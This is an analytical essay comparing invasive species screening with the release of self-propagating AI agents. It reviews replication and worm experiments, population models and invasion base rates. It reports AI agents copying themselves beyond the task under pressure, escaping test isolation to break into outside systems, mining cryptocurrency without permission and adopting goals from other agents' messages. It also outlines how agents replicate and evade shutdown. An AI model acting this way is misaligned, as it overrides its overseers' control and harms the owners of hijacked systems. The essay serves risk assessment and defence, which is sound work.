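# Lessons from invasive species screening for releasing self-propagating AI agents

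## What do introduced species and self-propagating AI agents have in common?

Invasion biology studies introduced species, meaning those that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, to places the species could not have reached unaided. Many introduced populations die out or stay local, but a few spread widely and do lasting damage, so governments have had to decide which species to let in, how closely to watch them and when to pay for their removal. Similar decisions are now coming up for AI agents, which are systems where a language model plans and carries out tasks with software tools. Some agents can start more copies of themselves, or earn the money needed to run more copies.

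The European rabbit in Australia is among the best-recorded introductions that went wrong. Five domestic rabbits came to Sydney with the first British settlers in 1788, and for seventy years colonists bred and moved rabbits without much consequence. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a settler in Victoria who wanted rabbits to hunt, asked his family in England to send some, and 24 reached Melbourne on Christmas Day. By 1865 Austin reported killing 20,000 on his estate. The descendants of the imported rabbits spread at about 100 km a year, and within fifty years rabbits occupied an area 13 times the size of their native range in Iberia. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared the DNA of 62 rabbits from across the mainland and found that 57 belonged to a single genetic group, which it traced to Austin's shipment.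 Rabbits still cost Australian farming about $200 million a year. A lethal virus introduced in 1950 to control them cut their numbers by more than 90%, but within two years the rabbits were evolving resistance and the virus was producing milder strains, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*.

Austin released his rabbits before anyone knew what they would do, and once they had bred beyond the estate, nobody could get them back. He had some reason to expect that they wouldn't spread, because earlier rabbits had mostly stayed put for seventy years. But those were largely domestic animals, and his shipment included wild ones, which Alves and colleagues think were better suited to the country. Someone deciding whether to release an AI agent that can copy itself would be in a similar position. Earlier agents may have done little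 harm, but the new one may differ from them in an important way that nobody has measured.

Several writers have compared AI with introduced species. In *Python Hunting* (2025), the lawyers Stone and Stone liken AI-driven robots that their owners abandon to the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades, and use the comparison to propose licensing and other rules. They cite earlier uses of the comparison by Sean McDonald and Martin Börjesson. In *On the Loose*, the policy writer Dean W. Ball likens self-supporting agents to a new species entering an ecosystem and argues for a system for identifying them. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses ecologists' population models to derive indicators of risk.

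### The stages of an invasion

Until 2011, zoologists mostly described invasion as a series of stages that a species reaches, and botanists as a series of barriers that stop it. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) combined the two into four stages with six barriers. The intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES uses the same scheme in its glossary entry on *invasion stages*. The paper covers only living things, and the two right-hand columns below extend its framework to AI agents. The last row adds impact, which the paper deliberately omits.

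| Stage | Barrier for a species | Counterpart for an AI agent | Barrier for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Geography | A developer builds the agent and runs it in a closed test environment | Lack of a capable model, or of tools to act with |
| Introduction | Captivity or cultivation | The agent runs outside the test environment, after a release or an escape | Isolation from the internet, access controls, the developer's refusal |
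| Establishment | Survival, reproduction | Copies keep running and start further copies, with no new release | Computing costs, shutdown, failed copying |
| Spread | Dispersal, environment | Copies run at new hosting companies and on new networks | Identity checks; unfamiliar defences, prices and rules |
| Impact | (outside the framework) | Harm to people, systems or markets | (outside the framework) |

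Transport is the poorest fit, because an agent has no native range and its developer creates it in what amounts to quarantine. The captivity barrier fits better, and so does its main weakness, which is that many species never face it. Ships, for example, carry marine animals across oceans in their ballast water and discharge them straight into a new harbour. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can bypass captivity in a similar way. Someone unconnected to the developer can put such a model into a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to act, and release it on the open internet without testing it.

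Introduced organisms can survive and even breed without their population becoming established. Blackburn and colleagues grade populations on a scale from A (still in the native range) to E (breeding and spreading at many sites), and they use the budgerigar, an Australian parrot, in some of their examples. Pet budgerigars occasionally escape in Britain and soon die. On Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, a free-flying flock bred between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. An agent that starts copies on its owner's cloud account also reproduces only with human support, and the whole population stops when the owner stops paying. In Florida, budgerigars spread quite widely but then declined for reasons nobody has identified, so even a population that spreads may not last.

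A spreading population has to establish itself repeatedly, in places less and less like the one where it started. Similarly, an agent's success at one lax hosting company would be only weak evidence of how it would do at a stricter one.

Blackburn and colleagues left impact out because harm and spread don't always occur together. They cite a single fox that reached Garden Island, off Western Australia, and did damage there without founding a population. AI agents have also already done harm without becoming established. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet during tests of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Definitions of "invasive" differ on whether harm is required. Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues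 (2024), in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science*, note that the UN's biodiversity convention counts a species as invasive only if it threatens biological diversity, whereas other definitions ask only whether it spreads. The plainer usage, in which "invasive" means established and spreading, leaves open whether the species does harm. Any figure for the share of species that "become invasive" depends on which definition is used.

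### What makes an agent self-propagating

A self-propagating AI agent is an AI system that can create running copies of itself or helpers, or gain the resources to do so, without a person approving each step. Some evaluators use a stricter definition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term self-replication only for an agent that sets up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the agent's application code, software environment and weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model).

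The strict definition is easy to test, because an evaluator can check whether a full replica exists, but it leaves out several ways a population of agents could grow. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, also count agents that run on stolen access credentials, agents built on a downloaded open-weight model, and existing AI systems that a group of agents recruits. However, they count a new unit only when it is active and able to help add more units. A copied file on a disk does not count, and a controlling agent and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. Without some rule like this, the broader definition would be hard to use, because many ordinary commercial agents start helpers for the length of a task.

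An AI agent may reproduce by copying its weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) ranks this as the most exact of five modes of reproduction and the one that takes the fewest resources, since copying a file produces identical offspring. The other modes involve training or altering a new model. Hintze showed that very small models can output a program that trains their successor, with occasional errors that later generations inherit, but found that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to teach its offspring. Copying weights is easier than training but still difficult, because a large model's weights can take up a terabyte, the copy needs powerful hardware to run on, and developers of closed models guard the file.

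An agent can avoid most of that by copying only its harness and memory, and leaving the model where it is. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes how agents built on OpenClaw, a free agent framework, could do this. About 50 KB of text files hold everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another, including its instructions and its notes to itself. To reproduce, the agent rents a server (perhaps with its owner's account), installs the framework from the public repository, copies the text files across and starts the new instance. Like its parent, the new instance sends its requests over the internet to a model that a company hosts. The essay credits the idea to RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute that included an "API only" case, in which an agent reaches its model only through a provider's interface.

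An agent this light depends on services that others control. The hosting company can switch off the server, the model's provider can refuse the requests, and payment services can freeze the funds. The agent may be able to get around these measures by changing provider, using an open-weight model or holding cryptocurrency. The essay argues that the harm would probably be closer to that of computer viruses than to that of stolen weights, but that the problem will probably arrive sooner because it requires less skill. Unlike exact copies of weights, an agent can also edit its own text files. Its copies inherit the edits, so versions that happen to spread well will become more common. Whether AI systems will truly evolve is disputed. Because of that possibility, one group of researchers has called for their reproduction to be kept under central human control, in a statement from the Hungarian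 research network HUN-REN.

The smallest thing an agent can pass on is a text instruction. Nothing has to be installed, because the receiving agents are already running and the message only has to change what they do. During the July incident, agents adopted goals from messages that other agents had left, and OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust such goals. If each recipient also passes the message on, the instruction spreads through agents whose owners started them for other purposes. The definition excludes messages that people must carry from one chatbot to another.

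### Resources, releases and escapes

Copying and acquiring resources are separate abilities, and an agent can have either without the other. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, make the separation explicit in a ladder of four levels. At level 1 a human sponsor pays for everything. At level 2 the agent pays for itself, which requires that

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends over the same period on running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Such an agent may be wealthy and still fragile, since closing the one account it runs on stops it regardless of its balance. Level 3 adds the ability to set up new instances elsewhere, and level 4 the ability to revise its own methods when conditions change. An agent that copies itself freely at its owner's expense does not fit neatly on this ladder.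 It has the reproductive part of level 3 without the income of level 2, and it is probably easier to stop than either.

Income matters more for self-propagating AI agents than for older self-copying software. A computer worm costs almost nothing to run, but every working copy of a capable agent uses a good deal of computing power. Ball regards the cost of that computing power as the only limit on replication that is intrinsic to AI.

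*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes self-replicating agents that people deploy deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. The July incident was an incomplete escape because, as Ball points out, the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers, where someone could have cut the power as a last resort. Deliberate release has also happened. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to raise funds and produce successors, and some lineages have died out under market pressure, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). The project uses secure hardware that can prevent even the person who deployed an agent from accessing its keys. Ball reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-supporting agents.

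Screening before import, the biologists' main tool, works on authorised releases, where one party proposes a candidate and another can reject it. It does little about escapes, which call for better quarantine and monitoring. The line between the two is not always clear, however. A developer that builds and tests a capable agent has accepted some chance of escape, and a company may approve an agent for office work without asking whether it could propagate. Similarly, the pythons in the Everglades probably descend from animals imported as pets, not for release into the wild.

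### Additions and losses

Whatever the agents copy and however they got out, their number rises only while additions exceed losses. Crawley and Tanaka write this down for the simplest case, in which every agent works alone. Let N be the number of active agents. In each interval of length τ, every agent makes one attempt to add others and succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. Over the same interval a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears, because they run out of money, lose access or get shut down. Expected additions are then κqN and expected losses μN, so

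τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller. If a successful attempt adds two agents and 10% of agents disappear in each interval, the threshold is a success rate of 5%. At 4%, a population of 1,000 gains 80 agents and loses 100. At 6%, it gains 120 and loses 100, and the growth compounds. If defenders become faster and remove 20% in each interval, the threshold doubles to 10%, and the agents with a 6% success rate die out although their abilities have not changed. Qu and colleagues describe the same condition, writing that a lineage of agents persists when it creates instances faster than others take them down.

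The formula treats κ and μ as constant, although computing power may become scarce and a large population may attract more attention than a small one. It also assumes that agents work alone. When they cooperate, q can rise with their number, and Crawley and Tanaka's fuller model covers that case. The formula also omits variation over time. Blackburn and colleagues stress that a population can breed and still fail if its long-run growth, which should be measured with a geometric average, is negative. A population that doubles in one interval and loses 60% in the next has shrunk by a fifth, even though the simple average of the two growth factors, 2 and 0.4, is above one. For agents, the bad interval might be a week in which a large hosting company changes its rules.

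A laboratory demonstration that an agent can copy itself provides evidence about q but much less about μ, which depends on how quickly hosting companies, model providers and security teams find and remove the copies.

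## Can AI agents already spread on their own?

By October 2026, AI agents had copied themselves across several generations, but only inside closed test networks that researchers had made easy to cross. Anthropic, which published its own replication tests that month, had found no agent replicating entirely outside human control, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (凤凰网, 2026).

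The tests vary in how close they come to self-replication. In some, the model installed a different model on the new machine rather than a copy of itself.

### Copying on request and copying unasked

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models on its RepliBench tests, which break replication into component tasks. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's interface, but badly at putting copies onto it and keeping their access to it. In one of the harder tasks, an agent had to deploy copies of itself across a network of machines, and a copy then had to do the same. AISI cautioned that a model might pass every component task and still fail to combine them, as small models did in later tests.

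In the same period, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported complete self-replication on a much easier task, which didn't require the agents to break into anything. The agents copied a running instance of themselves to another file system in about 30 steps of writing code and using a command line. The number of trials was small.

In these tests a person had told the agent to copy itself. In September 2025 a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would also do it without being told. The team gave 21 models ordinary operations work, such as matching the number of running instances to demand, and put some of them under pressure, for example by threatening to terminate them. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to make more copies than the work required. This is evidence that they were inclined to copy themselves, but not much evidence that they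 could do so unaided, because the job already gave them the means to start new instances. The extra copies relied on resources that people provided, like the budgerigars on Tresco, which bred on food that people put out. However, in December 2025 researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and used computing resources without permission to mine cryptocurrency.

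### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a US group, ran tests that added break-ins. AI agents had to hack into another computer, transfer the files a model needs and start the model there. The new copy could then move on to the next machine. The researchers had deliberately planted security flaws in the target computers. Palisade tested several versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba (listed in Euronews, 2026), and success rates varied widely.

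| Model doing the copying | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | itself | 6–19% |

The middle column matters as much as the last because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, so Palisade had Claude and GPT install one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models instead. Under the strict definition, which requires a complete copy of the agent including its weights, only the Qwen rows count as self-replication, and the best result is 33%. The 81% result still counts under the broader definition, since the agent set up a working helper. But that helper is a Qwen model, so whether it can set up another depends on what Qwen can do.

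Within twelve months, Anthropic's best result on this test rose from 6% to 81% and OpenAI's from 0% to 33%, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Larger models did not always do better. The Qwen model with 27 billion parameters beat an older one with 122 billion. A smaller model could also run on many more machines.

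Live in the Future lists several ways in which Palisade's setup favoured the attacker. The targets had flaws that a competent administrator would have fixed. The agents were explicitly told to replicate, and the harness approved their commands automatically. Every target also had the graphics processors (GPUs) that most AI models need, whereas an agent on the open internet would have to find such machines.

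The success rate for a single copy is also a limited guide to how likely a long line of copies is. Suppose each copy makes one independent attempt to produce the next. At an 81% success rate, a line reaches its fifth new copy about 35% of the time (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35). At 33%, it does so about 0.4% of the time. The chances are much higher if copies can try again or each produce several copies.

### A worm that carries its own model

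A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that a Toronto-led team built around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. The prototype works out an approach for each machine it reaches, whereas ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching a known list of flaws stops them.

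The prototype worm installs a full copy of its model on computers with a GPU. On weaker devices, it installs only the surrounding software, which sends prompts to a GPU machine the worm already controls. These smaller copies resemble the text-file copies in *Personality Self-Replicators*, except that the worm runs its own model on hijacked machines.

The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, which they had given weaknesses that are common in real companies. On average the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Runs reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. The paper also gives the share of the network taken over as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses that the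 worm correctly identified. Going from one machine to about 20 in a week equals an average doubling time of about 1.6 days, though growth probably slowed as easy targets ran out in so small a network.

Single attacks failed more often than they succeeded. The newsletter Import AI (2026) multiplied the approximate success rates for finding a weakness (80%), exploiting it (53%) and replicating (88%) to get roughly 37% for a full attack. The worm still reached 62% of the network, because a failed attempt rarely prevented another and any copy could try again. Two independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 60% of the time.

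Guan and colleagues stress that the worm runs on stolen machines, so it doesn't have to earn money to pay for computing, and each new infection costs whoever released it nothing. The worm also doesn't need an account with a model provider, so a provider can't stop it by closing its account.

The worm also used three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training ended. It learned about them by reading the published notices. This suggests that an agent could get past some unfamiliar defences by reading about their weaknesses.

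The researchers simplified the problem too, partly for safety. They left out features that would make the worm harder to detect, built in limits on its spread and kept it inside a virtual network. Small models tend to lose track of long tasks and know less about security, so the team built an elaborate harness that feeds the model the information it needs at each step. Prepared tools handled parts of the replication step, which had the highest success rate. The result therefore shows what a small model can do with a harness built by skilled people, and is weaker evidence that an ordinary office agent would start to spread by itself. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, told Scientific American that the study was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

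### Cheap home devices

The worm needed GPUs somewhere in the network. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether agents could replicate with much less computing hardware. They ran several experiments, each on a different part of the problem.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether cheap devices could run a capable model. The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Using many more devices would partly make up for the slow speed. *Claude团队又搞事*,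 a Chinese account of the study by 华尔街见闻, relays the researchers' estimate for Kimwolf, a criminal network that held more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. Split into groups of 15, a network that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the model. Their combined output would equal that of around 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. That is little by an AI company's standards, but no one could switch the network off in one place.

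Another experiment tested whether a small model could set up unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, got another small model running on 8 of 9 types of machine. The machines ranged from a small hobbyist board to Macs and a computer with a powerful gaming GPU. The researchers also let agents leave notes for their successors. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, although the model's weights didn't change. Giving Qwen a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, as an adviser made no measurable difference.

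The rabbits and pythons had no close equivalent of the agents' notes. A rabbit that learns to avoid a trap doesn't pass the lesson on in its genes, and rabbits adapted to the virus only as the susceptible ones died. Agents that write down what worked can pass it on after a single attempt, so a population of them could improve faster than selection alone would allow. But the gain may be limited to problems that recur, since a note about one type of device is of little use on another.

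The researchers tested the full copying cycle on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. They put a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

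The experiment was greatly simplified. The imitation devices required no login, so the researchers treat the result as an upper limit on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices, so it stayed on a separate server and directed the installation of a smaller model, Llama3.1-8B. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, but the researchers say a real worm would have no such single point of failure.

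Zhou and Freeman expect a population of agents on real devices to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days. They estimated that device preparation alone would take 28 to 51 hours using Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours using the Gemma model, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026). Even so, a population that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month if nobody interferes.

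They also forecast, as a rough estimate, that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate. The date seems to depend partly on the harness, because the Toronto worm's model, which fits on one GPU, had already chained the steps together in June with better tools around it.

### How far along the stages of invasion the tests reach

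These copying experiments all took place in closed environments, so none of them shows introduction. OpenAI's models reached the internet in the July incident, and a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos got out of its test environment and sent a message, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Both cases are evidence for introduction, because they show that a capable agent can pass the captivity barrier, but neither involved a spreading population.

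The evidence for reproduction is much stronger. The Fudan study and Palisade's Qwen results show a model producing a working copy of itself. The Toronto worm goes further because the copies it installed produced later copies themselves, up to seven generations in all. Zhou and Freeman's test also spread through a whole network, but all the reasoning ran in one place, so it is closer to one agent setting up eight machines than to eight agents each producing the next.

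The agents reproduced for seven generations in a closed network, where planted flaws and missing logins helped them much as keepers' food helps zoo animals. Zoos can breed animals for decades without learning whether those animals could survive outside. Similarly, a test like this can show that agents are able to reproduce in favourable conditions, but not how often they would meet such conditions or how long the copies would last once people started to remove them.

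The doubling times show how quickly defenders would have to clear infected devices. A population that doubles every three days grows by about 26% a day, so defenders would have to clear about 21% of the infected devices daily to hold it level. At the worm's average doubling time of 1.6 days, they would need to clear about 35%. A company that watches its own network might manage that. It is less clear who would do it for television boxes in people's homes, where the owner may notice nothing and the manufacturer may have stopped sending updates.

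Therefore, no one has yet shown that AI agents can establish themselves outside a test. The closest thing to a field trial is probably Spore.fun, where lineages of agents fund themselves, but people launched those agents, so the project is a poor guide to what would happen after an escape.

Simpler forms of spread could arrive before any of this. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* gave even odds that agents which copy only their text files would appear by the end of 2026, and expected them to behave like species that produce many offspring, invest little in each, and quickly fill any habitat that can support them. An instruction that agents pass to one another is an even simpler form. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had found self-copying instructions in simulated agents. Like the worm's generations, that result comes from an artificial population, so it doesn't show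 whether such instructions would last among agents whose owners were paying attention.

### What the doubters say

Anthropic's study drew the sharpest criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, wrote that it showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly told to spread and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic, taking the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

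Kurtzer is largely right about self-replication in that study. GLM-5.2 installed a different model and stayed on its server, so it did not meet the strict definition of self-replication. The researchers disclosed both this and the missing logins, and they claimed in their headline only that models "may be capable" of replicating without a data centre. Whether that wording is fair depends mostly on how much weight readers give the forecast for small models.

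The other tests weaken the complaint about hacking. The Toronto worm had to break into every machine it reached, through the kinds of weaknesses that real companies have, and Palisade's agents also had to break in. Both teams planted the flaws, so the success rates would be lower against well-maintained systems. But a worm can still spread if it finds enough poorly maintained ones, just as a species can spread through a region where most of the habitat is unsuitable.

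The orders to spread matter a great deal if an agent escapes by accident, because a model that replicates only when told to won't do so by itself, and the Shanghai work is only limited evidence that models copy themselves unasked. The orders matter very little if someone releases the agent deliberately, because that person can give them.

Size is a more practical obstacle. The most capable models may have trillions of parameters and have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. Even a small model takes up several gigabytes. A network operator can easily spot a television box that suddenly sends and receives that much data, and Zhou and Freeman suggest this as a defence. In the tests so far, a model large enough to copy itself reliably with little help was too large to travel unnoticed, and smaller models needed expert help. This protection gets weaker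 as small models improve, or if someone publishes a good harness, because the expert help can then be copied along with the model. The Toronto team withheld key parts of its harness for that reason, and is working with its university on a way for vetted researchers to request access.

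## What share of introductions turns harmful?

The copying tests show what agents can do in networks that researchers built for them, but not what share of releases would turn harmful. That share is the base rate, which is estimated across all candidates before anyone knows anything about a particular one. *What we know and don’t know about invasive vertebrates in Europe* (Jeschke, 2011) explains that governments need this figure for species to work out whether border controls against accidental introductions are worth the cost. Nobody has a base rate for AI agents, but biologists' estimates of the share of introduced species that do significant harm range from 1% to 16%.

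### The tens rule

The 1% figure comes from the tens rule, which the biologist Mark Williamson proposed with K. C. Brown in a 1986 study of British invasions and restated in a 1996 book. Under the rule, about 10 of every 100 species introduced to a region establish themselves, and about one of those 10 becomes a pest. A longer version starts with all the species that people transport. About one in ten of those escapes or is released, so about one transported species in 1,000 becomes a pest.

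Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) point out in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* that Williamson's 10% stood for a range of 5–20% at each step. Over two steps, that range allows 0.25% to 4% of introduced species to become pests, so the original rule's upper estimate was 16 times its lower one.

The evidence behind the tens rule was also thin. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, note that the original analysis covered small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in the book chapter *Tens Rule*, add that no model or theory explains why the share should be 10% rather than another low number. Even so, the rule was the seventh best known of 33 invasion hypotheses in a survey of more than 350 experts, and some biologists applied it to genetically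 modified organisms in the 1990s. *Biological Invasions* (Pearson, 2024), a US Forest Service overview, still presents it as a general pattern, with vertebrates as an exception.

### Later counts

The first serious evidence against the tens rule came from vertebrates. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) examined birds, mammals and freshwater fish that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread. Roughly one introduced species in four therefore became invasive, in the sense of spreading, compared with one in a hundred under the tens rule. Only about 5% of the vertebrates native to either continent had been introduced to the other, so Jeschke and Strayer concluded that the best way to control invasive vertebrates was to introduce fewer of them.

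*Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) extended the count to the whole world. Among mammals, 79% of introduced species established themselves, and 63% of those became invasive. The figures for birds were 50% and 34%. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 50% of introduced mammal species and 17% of introduced bird species became invasive.

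In 2012, Jeschke and colleagues found that the observed share fell within Williamson's 5–20% range in only 28% of 74 tests of the tens rule. In 2018, Jeschke and Pyšek pooled 102 tests from 65 publications. Like Blackburn and colleagues, they treated harm separately from the stages of invasion. On average, 51% of vertebrates got through each stage, compared with 24% of plants and 23% of invertebrates. Jeschke and Pyšek therefore proposed a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for everything else, and called the tens rule "a sort of zombie idea".

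About 25% of established species and about 16% of introduced species did significant damage, but the 16% figure rests on few studies. Eight covered plants, with an average of 6%, three covered invertebrates, with an average of 15%, and only two covered vertebrates. Definitions of harm also varied so much that the paper proposes no replacement figure.

The largest single count is Pfadenhauer and Bradley's database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. They defined the invasion rate as the percentage of established species with negative impacts. It averaged 17% for countries and 25% for continents, and ranged from 7.2% to 33.8% among well-sampled environments. Rates were higher on islands than on mainlands, and higher in the tropics than ecologists had expected. NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from the research centre Pfadenhauer and Bradley work with, suggests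 a "twenties rule" worldwide. However, the average for the northeastern US states and nearby Canadian provinces was 11.1%, so the tens rule still works there.

| Count | Species | Introduced species that established | Established species that went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | All | 10% | 10% became pests |
| Jeschke and Strayer | Vertebrates, Europe and North America | about 50% | about 50% spread |
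| Jeschke | Mammals, worldwide | 79% | 63% became invasive |
| Jeschke | Birds, worldwide | 50% | 34% became invasive |
| Jeschke and Pyšek | All, pooled tests | over 40% | over 30% spread; about 25% did harm |
| Pfadenhauer and Bradley | Plants, worldwide | not counted | 17% (countries) to 25% (continents) did harm |

### Why the figures disagree

Part of the disagreement is about failures that nobody wrote down. Suppose people introduce 100 species to an island, of which 10 establish themselves and 90 die out. If records survive for only 10 of the 90 failures, a later researcher will find 20 introductions and 10 successes, and will report a success rate of 50% when the true rate was 10%. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, argue that this happens in practice. They compared records of introduced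 birds with those in an earlier study, and found that missing failures had inflated the success rates. They regard tests of the tens rule that lack such data as inadequate. (Williamson had an interest in the outcome, since it was his rule.)

Jeschke and Strayer tried to limit this problem by studying larger vertebrates. Jeschke told the Cary Institute, a US ecological research centre, that these animals had better historical records, partly because people had often introduced them on purpose. But fur traders and hunters pick animals they expect to do well, so a high success rate among those animals may be a poor guide to species that arrive by accident. For insects, many of which arrive unnoticed in cargo, the US National Academies estimate that about 10% of introduced species establish themselves.

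Unrecorded failures matter less at the later step, from establishment to harm, because an established population can still be found, so the plant figures are probably the most reliable in the table. But Rodriguez-Cabal and colleagues note that people report invasive species more readily than non-invasive ones, which raises the measured rate. According to UMass Amherst, researchers have also surveyed Central and South America and Oceania less thoroughly than North America, so the count misses some harmful plants.

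The studies also define "invasive" differently. Jeschke and colleagues require only substantial spread, while Pfadenhauer and Bradley require damage. The share depends on the size of the region too. Jeschke and Pyšek observe that a species released in both Liechtenstein and the United States has a much better chance of finding somewhere suitable in the United States. An agent on the open internet can reach hosting companies in most countries, so the continental figures are probably a better guide for agents than the national ones.

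Unlike missing failures, which inflate the share, counting too early can understate it, because a species that arrived ten years ago and seems harmless may not have had long enough to spread. Pearson calls this an "invasion debt", meaning that even if all introductions stopped today, some species already present would still turn into pests. If researchers repeated a 1990s count with the same species and region, they would probably find a higher success rate, because people will have kept introducing the species that failed at first. The shares in the 84 tests that Jeschke and Pyšek could compare tended to rise with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

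Finally, counting species can give a very different answer from counting releases. Around 1890 someone released 35 pairs of starlings near Portland, Oregon. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds in New Zealand, Australia and the United States* dates the first accepted record of a starling in the state to 1943, so the released birds evidently died out. Starlings released elsewhere in the United States succeeded, and the species is now abundant across the country. A count of species records one success out of one, even though at least one release failed. Similarly, someone who counted Australia's rabbit releases in 1858, the year before Austin's shipment, would have concluded that rabbits were safe.

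These problems leave the share of introduced species that do harm uncertain by roughly a factor of ten. The 16% average is probably too high, because failed introductions are missing from the data and there are few studies. The tens rule's 1% looks too low, since even introduced plants, the group with the lowest average, averaged 6%. The estimate for species that have already established themselves, between one in six and one in four, is better supported.

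### One release and many

A low rate offers less protection than it seems to when there are many releases. If each release has a chance p of turning harmful, and the releases are independent, then the chance that at least one of n releases turns harmful is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each release has a 1% chance of turning harmful, the chance that 100 releases are all harmless is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 63%. If the chance per release is one in four, which is about the share of established species that do damage, ten releases have a 94% chance of producing at least one harmful outcome.

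| Chance per release | 10 releases | 100 releases | 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 16% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Making each release ten times safer would gain nothing overall if people then made ten times as many releases. This matters more for software than for animals, because starting another agent costs little. The table holds p fixed, but p also depends on the number of individuals in each release.

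Independence means that the outcome of one release gives no information about the others. That is roughly true of a hundred unrelated species arriving in a hundred different ports, but not of a hundred copies of the same AI model, which share the same abilities and flaws. If one copy can get past a hosting company's checks, the others probably can too.

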